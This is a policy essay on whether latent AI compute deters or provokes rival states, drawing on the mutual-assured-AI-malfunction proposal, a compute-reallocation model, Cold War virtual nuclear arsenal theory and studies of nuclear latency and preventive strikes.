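# Whether latent AI compute capacity stabilizes or destabilizes deterrence

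## What is latent AI compute, and why might it matter for deterrence?

Latent AI compute is processing power that a state, or the companies on its territory, uses for other purposes but could redirect at short notice to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It matters for deterrence because rivals may react to it before anyone redirects it. They might hold back from trying to build superintelligence themselves, knowing that an attempt would start a contest they could lose. They might also destroy the chips before they can be redirected.

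A data centre in Virginia might run chatbots and coding assistants for paying customers. If the US government ordered it, the operator could cut off those customers and use the same chips for experiments on a far stronger model. The Chinese government therefore has to decide how to assess the site while it is still doing ordinary business, and the US government has to do the same for data centres in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. It expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP.

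### Compute, dashes and counter-dashes

Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Analysts measure installed capacity in chips of a standard type, and the work those chips do over a period in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Latent compute capacity includes the chips, the electricity to run them and the engineers who know how to use them, so a country with many chips but no spare power has less latent capacity than you would expect from its chip count.

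Much of this capacity is already in use. Training new models used to dominate spending on frontier AI infrastructure, but according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, running finished models for users (inference) and continuing research appear to take a growing share. To the extent that the growth is in inference, latent capacity builds up as a by-product of selling AI services, without anyone having to plan it.

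A simple economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) can be used to calculate how much redirecting compute to capability research would speed up AI progress. In the model, a lab splits its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At a given level of AI capability, the pace of progress is proportional to (xK)^ε, where K is total compute and x is the share in capability research. Gan sets ε to one half, so quadrupling the research compute only doubles the pace. A lab at full speed has 50 percent of its compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers. Moving that 45 percent into capability research as well would speed progress up by a factor of √(0.95/0.50), or about 1.4. A country that started with only a tenth of its compute in capability research and went to the same 95 percent would gain a factor of about 3.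 (If ε were one, the factors would be 1.9 and 9.5.) The inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates, but it seems right that a country that is already racing has rather little compute in reserve compared with one that has a big commercial sector and modest research.

A dash is a concentrated national attempt to reach superintelligence before rivals can respond. Writers on nuclear weapons call the equivalent "breakout". Breakout time is the time from the decision to dash until the decisive capability exists, and nobody knows how long that is. Barnett and Scher (2025) list a version of this as an open question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They ask how long an actor would need to build a data centre, or to reach a given level of model capability, from different starting points. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best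 Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say most projections put the last stretch, from fully automated AI research to superintelligence, at months to years. David Abecassis, a critic they respond to, thinks automated research could finish in days to weeks.

A counter-dash is a dash started in response to a rival's. It can only spoil the original attempt if the country responding notices early and moves fast, so its value as a threat depends heavily on breakout time. In a similar scenario in Gan's model, two countries agree to pause, one advances in secret, and the other responds by restarting its own development. In the calibration, a follower six months behind that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is still observing the pause. If the follower waits two years before cheating, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has kept installing chips during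 the pause while the capability gap has stayed the same.

### Ways to deter, and reasons to attack first

Deterrence discourages a rival from acting by changing what it expects to happen if it does. Deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed. For example, if a government spreads its AI work over fifty sites, so that losing five would barely slow it, an attacker has little reason to try. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as when a government announces that it will answer any strike on its data centres by sinking the attacker's ships. Karl Mueller applies both ideas to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He points out that a defender mostly pays for denial up front, in hardening and duplicated investment. Punishment may look cheaper, but carrying out the threat can be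 costly, and rivals may doubt that the defender would do it. The defender also has to know who attacked, which may be unclear after a covert cyberattack.

A threatened counter-dash is closer to denial than to punishment. It would keep the state that dashed from gaining what it sought, sole possession of superintelligence, without directly harming that state.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, as when a state bombs a half-built chip factory whose output would tip the balance in five years. A pre-emptive attack responds to a belief that the rival is about to act, as when a state cuts the power to a cluster because its spies report that a dash will begin the next morning. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that pre-emptive war may be legal while preventive war usually is not. He considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant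 to the AI race, and he thinks leaders' beliefs about how close a rival has come matter more than how close it really is. Latent compute blurs the distinction because a cluster that serves customers is a target only for preventive attack, but new orders could make it a target for pre-emptive attack without any new construction.

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a confrontation gains by acting first. Two air forces with their planes parked in the open don't have it, because whichever attacks first destroys the other's planes on the ground. Hardened shelters would remove much of the temptation to strike first. The owner of exposed planes also feels use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to use a capability now because an enemy may soon destroy it. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that even advanced AI would be unlikely to cause a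 premeditated nuclear first strike. He sees more risk in reciprocal fears during an intense crisis, when each side may act because it expects the other to.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players faced the same problem with AI policy. Some of their possible responses might have helped American AI development but could have undermined crisis stability. How seriously the players took those options depended on how large an advantage they expected a state to gain by being the first to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.

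### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its best-known idea is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer MAIM as both a prediction and a recommendation. A state with sole control of superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival, and a state that lost control of it could threaten everyone's, so rivals have reason to act before either happens. They also have the means to act. Hendrycks and Khoja, defending the proposal six months later, note that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most labs is lax.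 MAIM's proponents want governments to make the threat explicit and orderly, and to agree on ways of watching each other's projects, so that no state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence.

The proposal describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage to learn what a rival's project is doing. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected. If that is not enough, a state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or nearby power plants. Physical attacks on data centres come next, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these are probably unnecessary, followed by threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also see the lower steps as communication, because they show a rival that it has alarmed others and that those others will go further.

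They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems engineer their own successors with little human involvement. A dash would very likely include it.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the mechanism is different. MAD deters a nuclear attack through the prospect that the victim will destroy the attacker in return. Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival before the rival has attacked anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call it pre-emption, though much of it would count as preventive in the terms defined above. They argue that MAIM is less demanding than MAD because it does not depend on retaliation and can deter even if the victim never learns who did the damage. That makes it mainly deterrence by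 denial. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers the same difference a flaw. He argues that MAD depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a policy. Like several other critics, he also doubts that the threat is credible.

The other two parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* are nonproliferation, which concerns keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, and competitiveness. Under competitiveness, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang urge states to expand domestic chip manufacturing, largely because a war in Taiwan could cut off the supply of the best chips. This is reasonable advice for securing supply, but it is in tension with MAIM, because a country that makes its own chips is likely to have more of them at home that it could one day redirect to a dash.

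A defender of the paper could reply that the red line applies to how chips are used, so a country may own any number of them as long as it does not hand AI research over to AIs. This is a fair reply, but having more chips shortens the step from permitted to forbidden use, and rivals have to plan for a country taking it.

Domestic factories also weaken a means of sabotage that MAIM relies on. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would work partly because the supply chain is fragile, so powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China could interrupt chip production in Taiwan by blockading the island, but to interrupt production in Arizona it would have to attack or sabotage a plant in the United States.

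### Two views of latent compute

On one view, latent compute makes a dash for superintelligence pointless. A state that dashes hopes to be the only one with superintelligence for long enough to profit from it. If its rival has a large stock of chips and can switch them over quickly, the rival will dash too, and the first state will get a dangerous race instead of a monopoly. Both governments can see this in advance, so neither starts. Neither has to bomb anything, and both can keep selling AI services, since the same equipment provides the deterrent and the income. On this view, the standoff would be safer if both sides had more latent compute and could switch it over faster. Some strategists once made a similar case for virtual nuclear arsenals, which states would keep unassembled and could rebuild if a rival broke the rules.

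The opposing view is that a large stock of chips that can be repurposed quickly looks to rivals like a dash that could begin at any moment. A rival with fewer chips cannot count on winning the race that would follow, and it may not find out in time that the race has begun. Its best chance may be to sabotage the chips early, while they are still serving customers. The owner can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to start the dash before it loses the chips, even if it would otherwise have left them in commercial use. A confrontation over something else, such as Taiwan, could then push either side to act. On this view, every addition to the stock makes the next crisis more dangerous.

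Both views assume that superintelligence would be decisive and could arrive suddenly enough for a dash to make sense. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could make a state highly confident of disarming a rival whose nuclear forces are well protected. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields. If they are right, latent compute has less to deter, and states have less reason to sabotage it. Leaders who believe otherwise could still act on that belief.

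Parts of both views are reconstructions rather than published positions. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have argued in print that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher have published a more guarded version, in which mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only while states can see into each other's AI projects and can still damage them. The claim that rivals would attack chips still serving customers extends the sabotage argument beyond the projects it was meant to cover, and the use-it-or-lose-it point is adapted from an argument about vulnerable nuclear forces.

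The stabilizing view is mostly a reconstruction. It adapts the case for virtual nuclear arsenals, replacing warhead parts with chips, and the closest published work is Gan's model of a restart after cheating. Two other published proposals share some of its aims without using a counter-dash as the deterrent. Mazarr wants the United States and China to renounce attacks on each other's AI progress, and Washington to keep pace in AI and build resilience at home. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter any military capabilities a rival gets from AI.

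## Why did some strategists think unbuilt nuclear weapons could deter?

Some strategists thought that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could deter an enemy even after the weapons were gone. In their view, a state that broke a disarmament agreement would have the only nuclear weapons for a few days or weeks, until its rival rebuilt too. It would gain so little that it would not bother to rebuild. The case for latent compute as a stabilizer is based on this reasoning.

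The argument starts from the fact that disarmament cannot remove the ability to make weapons. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped found the theory of deterrence, discussed the subject in a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, and again in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The book gives the example of the United States, which was nearly disarmed by 1944 standards when the Second World War broke out. Almost none of the munitions that American forces went on to use existed in September 1939, which delayed the American part in the war but did not prevent it. The United States also invented the atomic bomb during the war, and Schelling remarks that next time would be easier.

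In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), Schelling also recalls asking in 1976 what it means to "have" the bomb. India had exploded a device a couple of years earlier and claimed to want only peaceful explosions. He compares the question to asking whether Switzerland has an army. Not really, he says, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A useful answer would be a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce, how powerful and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build two weapons. Schelling thought that India, having already produced some, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. On this view, a country that dismantles its arsenal will need longer to produce weapons but will always be able to.

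### From dismantled weapons to a deterrent

Suppose two nuclear states agree to dismantle all their weapons, but each keeps the engineers and workshops it would need to rebuild and makes sure the other knows. A state that cheated would rebuild in secret, hoping to be the only nuclear power for long enough to dictate terms. But its rival is watching and would start to rebuild as soon as it noticed. The cheater would have a short monopoly and then face a rival with nuclear weapons again, roughly as it did before the treaty but with worse relations. Both states can work this out in advance, so neither starts to rebuild.

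In the 2009 essay, Schelling briefly describes how former nuclear powers could deter each other by making it known that they would promptly match any rearmament. He had explained in 1966 that for such a threat to be sufficient, the consequences of breaking a disarmament agreement would have to be plainly bad for everyone, and should depend little on who broke it first or mobilized fastest.

Jonathan Schell, a writer at *The New Yorker*, based his plan for abolishing nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984) on the idea that the ability to rebuild them could deter attack. John Clarke, a reader who wanted critics to take the argument seriously, summarized it that October in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that because people will always know how to make the weapons, the weapons can still deter after they are abolished. Schell hoped technical experts could confirm that a state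 would keep a credible deterrent if it could rearm in about a month. *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, a sceptical article in The New Republic, listed the plan's steps as a freeze on arsenals at their existing size, then an agreement to abolish them, and finally defences against nuclear attack. Some peace campaigners also disliked the plan. Roy McFarlane (1984), reviewing the book for the Peace Calendar, objected that the plan continued the policy of deterrence, and he suspected that Schell had chosen a route military planners would accept.

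Mazarr's *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995), an article in the journal *Survival*, returned to the idea after the Cold War. Mazarr also edited a 1997 volume on virtual arsenals, to which the political scientist Kenneth Waltz contributed *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*. A state that keeps weapon parts in storage can be much closer to a working force than one that keeps only the knowledge of how to build weapons. Assembling stored parts might take days, while making new plutonium or enriched uranium (fissile material, the explosive core of a bomb) would take far longer.

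Compared with an ordinary arsenal, these schemes mainly give leaders more time before they can launch. Clarke thought dismantling the weapons would reduce the risk that accidents or "momentary passions" could start a nuclear war. For example, a president who wakes to a false alarm can't launch a missile whose warhead is in pieces. Schelling adds that weapons are the most urgent targets in a war, so getting rid of them also removes targets.

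### How long would a cheater have a monopoly?

Suppose each side needs 30 days to rebuild its weapons and 5 days to notice that the other has started. If one side cheats and starts on day 0, it has weapons on day 30. Its rival notices on day 5, starts at once and has weapons on day 35, so the cheater is the only nuclear power for 5 days.

If the rival instead needs 90 days to rebuild, it still starts on day 5 but finishes on day 95, so the monopoly lasts 65 days. In general, the monopoly lasts for the time the rival takes to notice and rebuild, minus the time the cheater takes to rebuild.

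| Cheater rebuilds in | Rival rebuilds in | Rival notices after | Length of cheater's monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| 30 days | 90 days | 5 days | 65 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 5 days | None; the rival finishes 55 days earlier |
| 30 days | 30 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| 300 days | 300 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| 300 days | 330 days | 5 days | 35 days |

The 90-day state in these examples can never gain a monopoly by cheating, but it also can't do much to deter the 30-day state. This is why Schelling wanted disarmament agreements to aim at "stable equal readiness for rearmament". He expected that just banning weapons and closing factories would produce this only by coincidence, so someone would have to design for it.

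He was less sure that negotiators should make rebuilding as slow as possible, since a longer race doesn't necessarily reduce the incentive to finish first. It can, however, make a small head start matter less, leave time to renegotiate, and make a fast starter less confident of winning. The table partly supports this. If both sides need 300 days to rebuild instead of 30, the cheater's monopoly still lasts 5 days, but its rival has 295 days instead of 25 between noticing the cheating and the cheater's first weapon. But small differences in rebuilding speed have a larger effect in a longer race. A rival that is 10 percent slower adds 3 days to the monopoly in a 30-day race and 30 days in a 300-day race. Slow rebuilding is therefore reassuring only if both sides can rebuild at nearly the same speed.

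These calculations also assume that the rival acts on the day it notices. If a government sees ambiguous evidence on day 5 and debates it for ten days, the other side's monopoly lasts 15 days instead of 5. Schelling wanted an arrangement in which governments could take their time responding to ambiguous evidence, so a ten-day debate should not be fatal.

Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied to Clarke in The New York Review of Books that a country that had got rid of all its nuclear weapons could not rearm in about 30 days. He gave no reasons, and Schelling's later guess about India suggests otherwise. Much of the disagreement probably depends on what the country has kept. If it has given up its fissile material, Zuckerman seems likely to be right. If it has stored finished parts, a month looks plausible, but a cheater could then rearm just as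 quickly.

A government also could not be sure how much material its rival had kept. Schelling pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that water at the bottom of a well would hide its radiation. He thought the only reason to doubt that such hiding would succeed was the fear of a whistle-blower. He also expected responsible governments to make sure they had some material available for a crisis, and to assume that other responsible governments would do the same. If a state thought to need 30 days to rebuild could really do it in 10, its monopoly in the first example would last 25 days rather than 5, and its rival would not know this in advance.

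### What is a short monopoly worth?

The argument holds only if a short lead in rebuilding is nearly worthless, which Schelling doubted. He wrote in 1966 that between two sides without nuclear weapons, a difference in rebuilding speed could settle the outcome, in a race of a few days as much as in one of several months. A government that expected to have a few dozen megatons before its rival did (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT) would also expect to dominate that rival. If its advantage looked overwhelming, it might be able to deliver an ultimatum instead of fighting.

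A defender of virtual arsenals could reply, with some justification, that a few weapons would not be decisive. A few dozen megatons equals well over a thousand Hiroshima bombs. If the cheater in the first example makes one Hiroshima-sized bomb a day, it will have about six when its rival finishes its first, with a combined power of less than a tenth of a megaton. Those bombs could kill an enormous number of people, but they would not disarm a large country. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not use this position to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

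The reply is weaker against a true virtual arsenal. A state with stored parts for a hundred warheads of 300 kilotons each might assemble all of them within the same five days, for a total of 30 megatons. The value of a lead therefore depends on how fast weapons can be produced after the first one, as well as on the number of days. This is why Schelling asked for a schedule of production rather than just the date of the first weapon.

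The defences in the last stage of Schell's plan might make a lead less valuable, since a system that a thousand warheads would overwhelm might stop six. But they could also help a cheater planning an attack, by protecting it from whatever its victim managed to rebuild. Schelling regarded defences against retaliation as close substitutes for offensive power. In a world with very few weapons, anything that reduces the scale of retaliation also makes starting a war less risky for the attacker.

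### Attacks on the places where weapons are rebuilt

A bigger problem is that a few weapons could stop the other side from rebuilding. In the first example, the rival is 25 days into its work when the cheater finishes. If the cheater uses its first weapons on the rival's workshops, the rival has to start again. The cheater's monopoly, which was supposed to be worthless, then lasts for as long as it can find and destroy new workshops.

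Schelling thought that if disarmed states went to war and raced to rearm, they would use their first few nuclear weapons against each other's nuclear facilities. He compared these facilities to the king in chess, because each side would put protecting its own and destroying the enemy's above everything else. A state could win just by rearming first, without overcoming its enemy's defences. He thought such a war might at least be less destructive than one between armed nuclear powers, because the victim could not hit back, so the attacker could take its time and leave room for a ceasefire.

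The attacker might not need nuclear weapons either. Schelling mentions high explosives, commandos and saboteurs, and Israel used ordinary bombs to destroy an Iraqi reactor in 1981. This weakens the original argument, because it gives both sides an alternative to racing. The cheater could raid its rival's workshops on day 0, before rebuilding anything. The rival could notice the cheating on day 5 and spend the next 25 days trying to destroy the cheater's workshops instead of matching its work. In the 2009 essay, Schelling combines the two responses, saying that matching a rival's rearmament might mean hurrying to have a weapon to use against its nuclear facilities.

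In 1966 he proposed dispersing and duplicating the standby facilities and the reserve staff. A few sites that were easy to find might invite a preventive war, though a very limited one. If each side had fifty small workshops in unknown places, six bombs would not slow either one down much. This seems right in principle, and the United States protected its Minuteman missiles the same way, spreading them out so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one.

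By 2009, though, Schelling worried that taking weapons apart could have the opposite effect. He was discussing proposals to store warheads away from their missiles. An enemy could then disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together. Warheads kept in a few central stores would also be easier to attack. The concern applies even more to a virtual arsenal, which has more separate parts and takes more steps to assemble.

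He also noticed that if inspectors can visit the places where a country stores its warheads, the country can no longer rely on hiding those places from an attacker. Deterrence through rebuilding needs inspectors to notice cheating within days, but it also needs rebuilding sites that an enemy can't find or can't destroy. A country could bury its sites or build more than anyone could hit, but both options are expensive and hard to reconcile with disarmament.

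### The race to rebuild in a crisis

Schelling wrote the 2009 essay in response to a new movement for complete nuclear disarmament. Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn, four senior figures in American foreign and defence policy, had started the movement with newspaper articles in 2007 and 2008. Schelling complained that hardly anyone had openly questioned its goal. He named the political scientist Charles Glaser, who had published *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* in 1998, as one of the exceptions. He had also seen no one discuss what would happen if a major war broke out.

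Schelling thought every responsible government would have to assume that others would begin rebuilding nuclear weapons once war started, or even once it looked likely. It would therefore begin too, secretly or perhaps very publicly. The first to finish might bomb its enemies' rebuilding sites and demand surrender. It might instead threaten a nuclear attack unless they let its inspectors or saboteurs search their countries for laboratories and fissile material, or it might try to kill their leaders with a nuclear strike. Schelling notes that all of these would be done in self-defence.

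The most serious objection to the argument is that the threat to rebuild no longer deters once each side expects the other to rebuild whatever happens. In peacetime, a state that leaves its weapons in pieces can expect its rival to do the same, and can expect the rival to rebuild if it cheats. But if the rival will rebuild anyway, a state gains nothing by holding back, and all that remains undecided is which side finishes first.

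The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) published a similar objection. In a major war between countries able to build nuclear weapons, each would have a very strong incentive to rearm first and use the weapon to stop the other. That incentive would be much stronger than in the Second World War, when few people understood what nuclear weapons could do or knew how to build them. On this view, it is unclear how countries could ever convince each other that they would rather lose a major war than rebuild.

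It would also be hard to take precautions without causing alarm. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling recalls the Tsar in July 1914, trying to decide whether mobilizing against Austria would frighten Germany into mobilizing against France. A government that readied its nuclear workshops in a crisis would have a similar problem. In the 2009 essay, Schelling describes two conflicting rules for such preparations. They should be invisible, so as not to alarm the enemy, but also visible enough that the enemy can see when nobody is making them. Early detection depends on the second rule, but detection good enough to catch a cheater in 5 days will also pick up a nervous government's precautions, and a rival may not be able to tell them from cheating.

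Schelling concluded that former nuclear powers would keep hair-trigger plans to rebuild, along with lists of each other's facilities to attack, and that every crisis would be a nuclear crisis. "It would be a nervous world," he wrote, and he did not want to trade the existing quiet between the established nuclear powers for it. He had been less pessimistic in the 1960s, when he thought disarmament could be either more stable or less stable than an armed world, depending on its design.

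Some fear of a race to rebuild may be useful, because it may lead governments to avoid the small wars that could start one. Schelling made the same point about armed states, saying a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes the passengers more careful. But he thought the danger was almost bound to be too little stability rather than too much. In the 2009 essay, he also suggested that governments in a crisis might agree to rearm together. Each would build a small force, just enough to deter, under the same inspections that had policed disarmament. The idea is attractive, but they would have to negotiate it while each feared that the other was using the talks to get ahead.

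Better relations between states would also weaken the motive to rebuild. But if relations were good enough that neither side would rebuild even in a war, a virtual arsenal would have very little left to deter.

Another possible answer is enforcement, which Schelling considered in 1966 by imagining an international military force that would police disarmament. He thought its hardest problem would be a major country that decided to rearm on its own. Few people would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons on such a country, especially if it was openly building a modest force meant only for retaliation. He asked what the international force should do if an American party campaigned on rearmament, won the election and waited until inauguration day to renounce the treaty. The force could send paratroopers to seize the government before it rebuilt anything, but a force able to do that could easily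 take over any country. Enforcement looks more promising against a crash programme to build bombs and long-range aircraft, since fewer people would accept that as self-defence.

No two rival nuclear powers have tried any of this. Zuckerman told Clarke that governments were simply not prepared to dismantle their weapons, and he has been right so far. The case for and against virtual arsenals therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what governments would do. Within that reasoning, unbuilt weapons could deter under these conditions:

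- Both sides can rebuild in about the same time, and both believe this. Hidden material or a store of finished parts on one side would break the condition even if the official figures matched.
- Each side would notice cheating early in the rebuilding period, and its government would act on the evidence within days.
- A state could not win a war, or force a surrender, with the weapons it could make during its lead.
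- Rebuilding sites and key staff would survive an attack, including one with ordinary explosives or saboteurs, even though inspectors know enough about them to detect cheating.
- In a crisis, each side still expects the other to hold off rebuilding as long as it does so itself.

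## Has nuclear latency prevented attacks or provoked them?

Dozens of countries have had something close to a virtual arsenal in the form of nuclear latency, the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them quickly. The evidence on whether latency prevents or provokes attacks is mixed. Rivals have mostly left alone latent states that seemed content to stay without nuclear weapons, but have sometimes bombed states that seemed determined to get them. Latency itself may not have protected the first group, since many of those states also had powerful allies or no enemy likely to attack.

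The hardest step in making a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, so researchers usually call a country latent once it has a plant that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists all the known plants of this kind built between 1939 and 2012, about 250 of them. It counts 31 countries that reached latency, of which only 10 went on to build nuclear weapons. It also reports preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to be the target of a militarized dispute, in which one state threatens or uses force against another.

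Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes, and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". On that basis, they expected the nuclear capability Iran kept under its 2015 agreement to limit its programme to harm its economy and security more than it helped.

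### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they ask different things of latency. Mehta and Whitlark asked whether it could substitute for an operational arsenal, and unsurprisingly, it can't. Fuhrmann and Tkach asked only whether latent states got into fewer disputes. Latency could reduce disputes a little and still be a poor substitute for real weapons. But this doesn't resolve the whole disagreement, because the claim that latency invites coercion directly contradicts the idea that it makes a state safer.

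How a study defines latency also affects its results. A broad definition includes both a country whose laboratory separates a few grams of plutonium and one whose commercial plant could supply a bomb programme. Lodgaard, reviewing a later book by Fuhrmann that covers 33 countries, reports that 13 only reached the laboratory stage, 10 could make enough material for at least one bomb, and the other 10 built weapons. A rival has little reason to fear a few grams, so a study that treats the first two groups alike will probably understate any effect the larger plants have, good or bad.

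The most important difference between studies may be whether they separate countries by apparent intent. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) does this by distinguishing restrained from unrestrained nuclear programmes. A country with a restrained programme keeps the option of a bomb open without pursuing it. It might join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, admit inspectors and do no work on explosives or test sites. A country with an unrestrained programme is racing to build a bomb, as the United States was in the Manhattan Project.

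In one test, Fuhrmann uses votes at the United Nations to measure how similar the foreign policies of rival states were between 1946 and 2010. He matches pairs in which one state gained an enrichment or reprocessing plant with similar pairs in which neither did, and compares how the votes changed in the two groups. If the newly latent state had a restrained programme, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar, and this lasted for at least six years. If the programme was unrestrained, they became 10 to 32 percent less similar.

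An average across both kinds of programme could mislead. The middle of the first range is a gain of 10 percent, and the middle of the second is a loss of 21 percent. In a sample with two restrained programmes for every unrestrained one, the average effect would be almost zero. Adding a few unrestrained programmes would make latency look harmful, and removing a few would make it look helpful. Mehta and Whitlark studied other outcomes, so this may not explain their result, but two careful studies could disagree just because they had different mixtures of countries.

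In his other tests, Fuhrmann finds that countries with restrained programmes had fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Countries with unrestrained programmes deterred less reliably, started arms races and ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

The finding about rivals' weapons is the closest nuclear parallel to a counter-dash. In the book's opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann calls the mechanism "deterrence by proliferation", in which a state threatens to build nuclear weapons if its rival does something it dislikes, such as building its own. Egypt's president Nasser made this threat to Israel in 1961, but Israel built the bomb anyway. Like the threat to rebuild a dismantled arsenal, this threat works only if the rival believes that the latent state would otherwise stay unarmed. It is also weak against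 a rival that is more afraid of another state. North Korea probably expected its 2006 nuclear test to make South Korea want the bomb more, but it was more worried about the United States.

I would not lean too heavily on the sizes of these effects.

UN votes are only indirect evidence about decisions to bomb. Restraint may also result from good relations rather than cause them, because a government that is getting on better with its rival can hold back more safely. Matching similar pairs adjusts only for the differences that researchers have measured.

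Volpe argues in *Atomic Leverage* (2017) that states trying to extract concessions from Washington do best with a moderate amount of latency. If they have too little, the threat to build a bomb is empty, and if they have too much, other governments assume the bomb is coming anyway and see no point in making concessions to prevent it. He developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*. Fuhrmann instead expects a state's influence to grow as it gets closer to a bomb, provided it can still reassure others. They differ partly because Volpe studies states that want something new, while Fuhrmann mostly studies states trying to keep what they have. But they also disagree about whether a state on the threshold can still reassure others, and here Japan's case supports Fuhrmann while Iran's supports Volpe.

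Leaders of latent states have often believed that latency protects them. Fuhrmann cites a 1978 Brazilian government document which said that latency increased the country's bargaining power, and a former Japanese defence minister who called it a tacit nuclear deterrent. However, these statements only show what officials in latent states hoped. Better evidence would be a government that abandoned a planned attack because the target might build a bomb. In 1991 Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the Gulf, feared that Iraq might already have a crude nuclear device, but the American-led coalition still launched its ground war.

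### Which programmes do states attack?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tests what made this more likely. A history of violent conflict between the two states made it more likely (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006), and another team got the same result in 2020 using the original data and code. The effect is statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so its size is very uncertain. States were also more likely targets if their governments were highly autocratic or their foreign policies differed sharply from the attacker's.

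More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough.

This is hard to reconcile with some individual cases. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States decided against bombing Chinese nuclear facilities in the 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. India never attacked the plant, partly because it feared condemnation. One possible explanation is that the dataset includes attacks that governments only considered, so a government that plans a strike and then cancels it for fear of the consequences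 still appears in the data. Fear of retaliation might therefore often stop governments from carrying out strikes, even if it does little to stop them from planning them.

Four cases help to separate the possible explanations:

| Case | Closeness to a weapon | Relations with likely attackers | Prospects for an attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Not close | Had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973 | One main site to destroy | Israel destroyed the reactor |
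| Syria, 2007 | Not close; reactor not yet running | Had fought Israel in 1973 | One known site | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Japan | Within a year, on a 1999 American estimate | Tense relations with China and North Korea | Many facilities and an American alliance | No attack |
| Iran, 2025 | Close; working enrichment plants | Long hostility with Israel and the United States | Several sites, one deep under a mountain | Israel and the United States bombed it |

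How close a state is to a weapon explains little by itself about whether it will be attacked. Japan has been much closer than Iraq or Syria ever were, and nobody has attacked it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor even though France had supplied it for peaceful purposes and international inspectors were monitoring it. An attacker has good reasons to strike early. Bombing a reactor before it starts up avoids spreading radioactive material, and a young programme may depend on a single site. Israeli officials, for example, were confident that the reactor at al Kibar was the whole of Syria's bomb-relevant programme.

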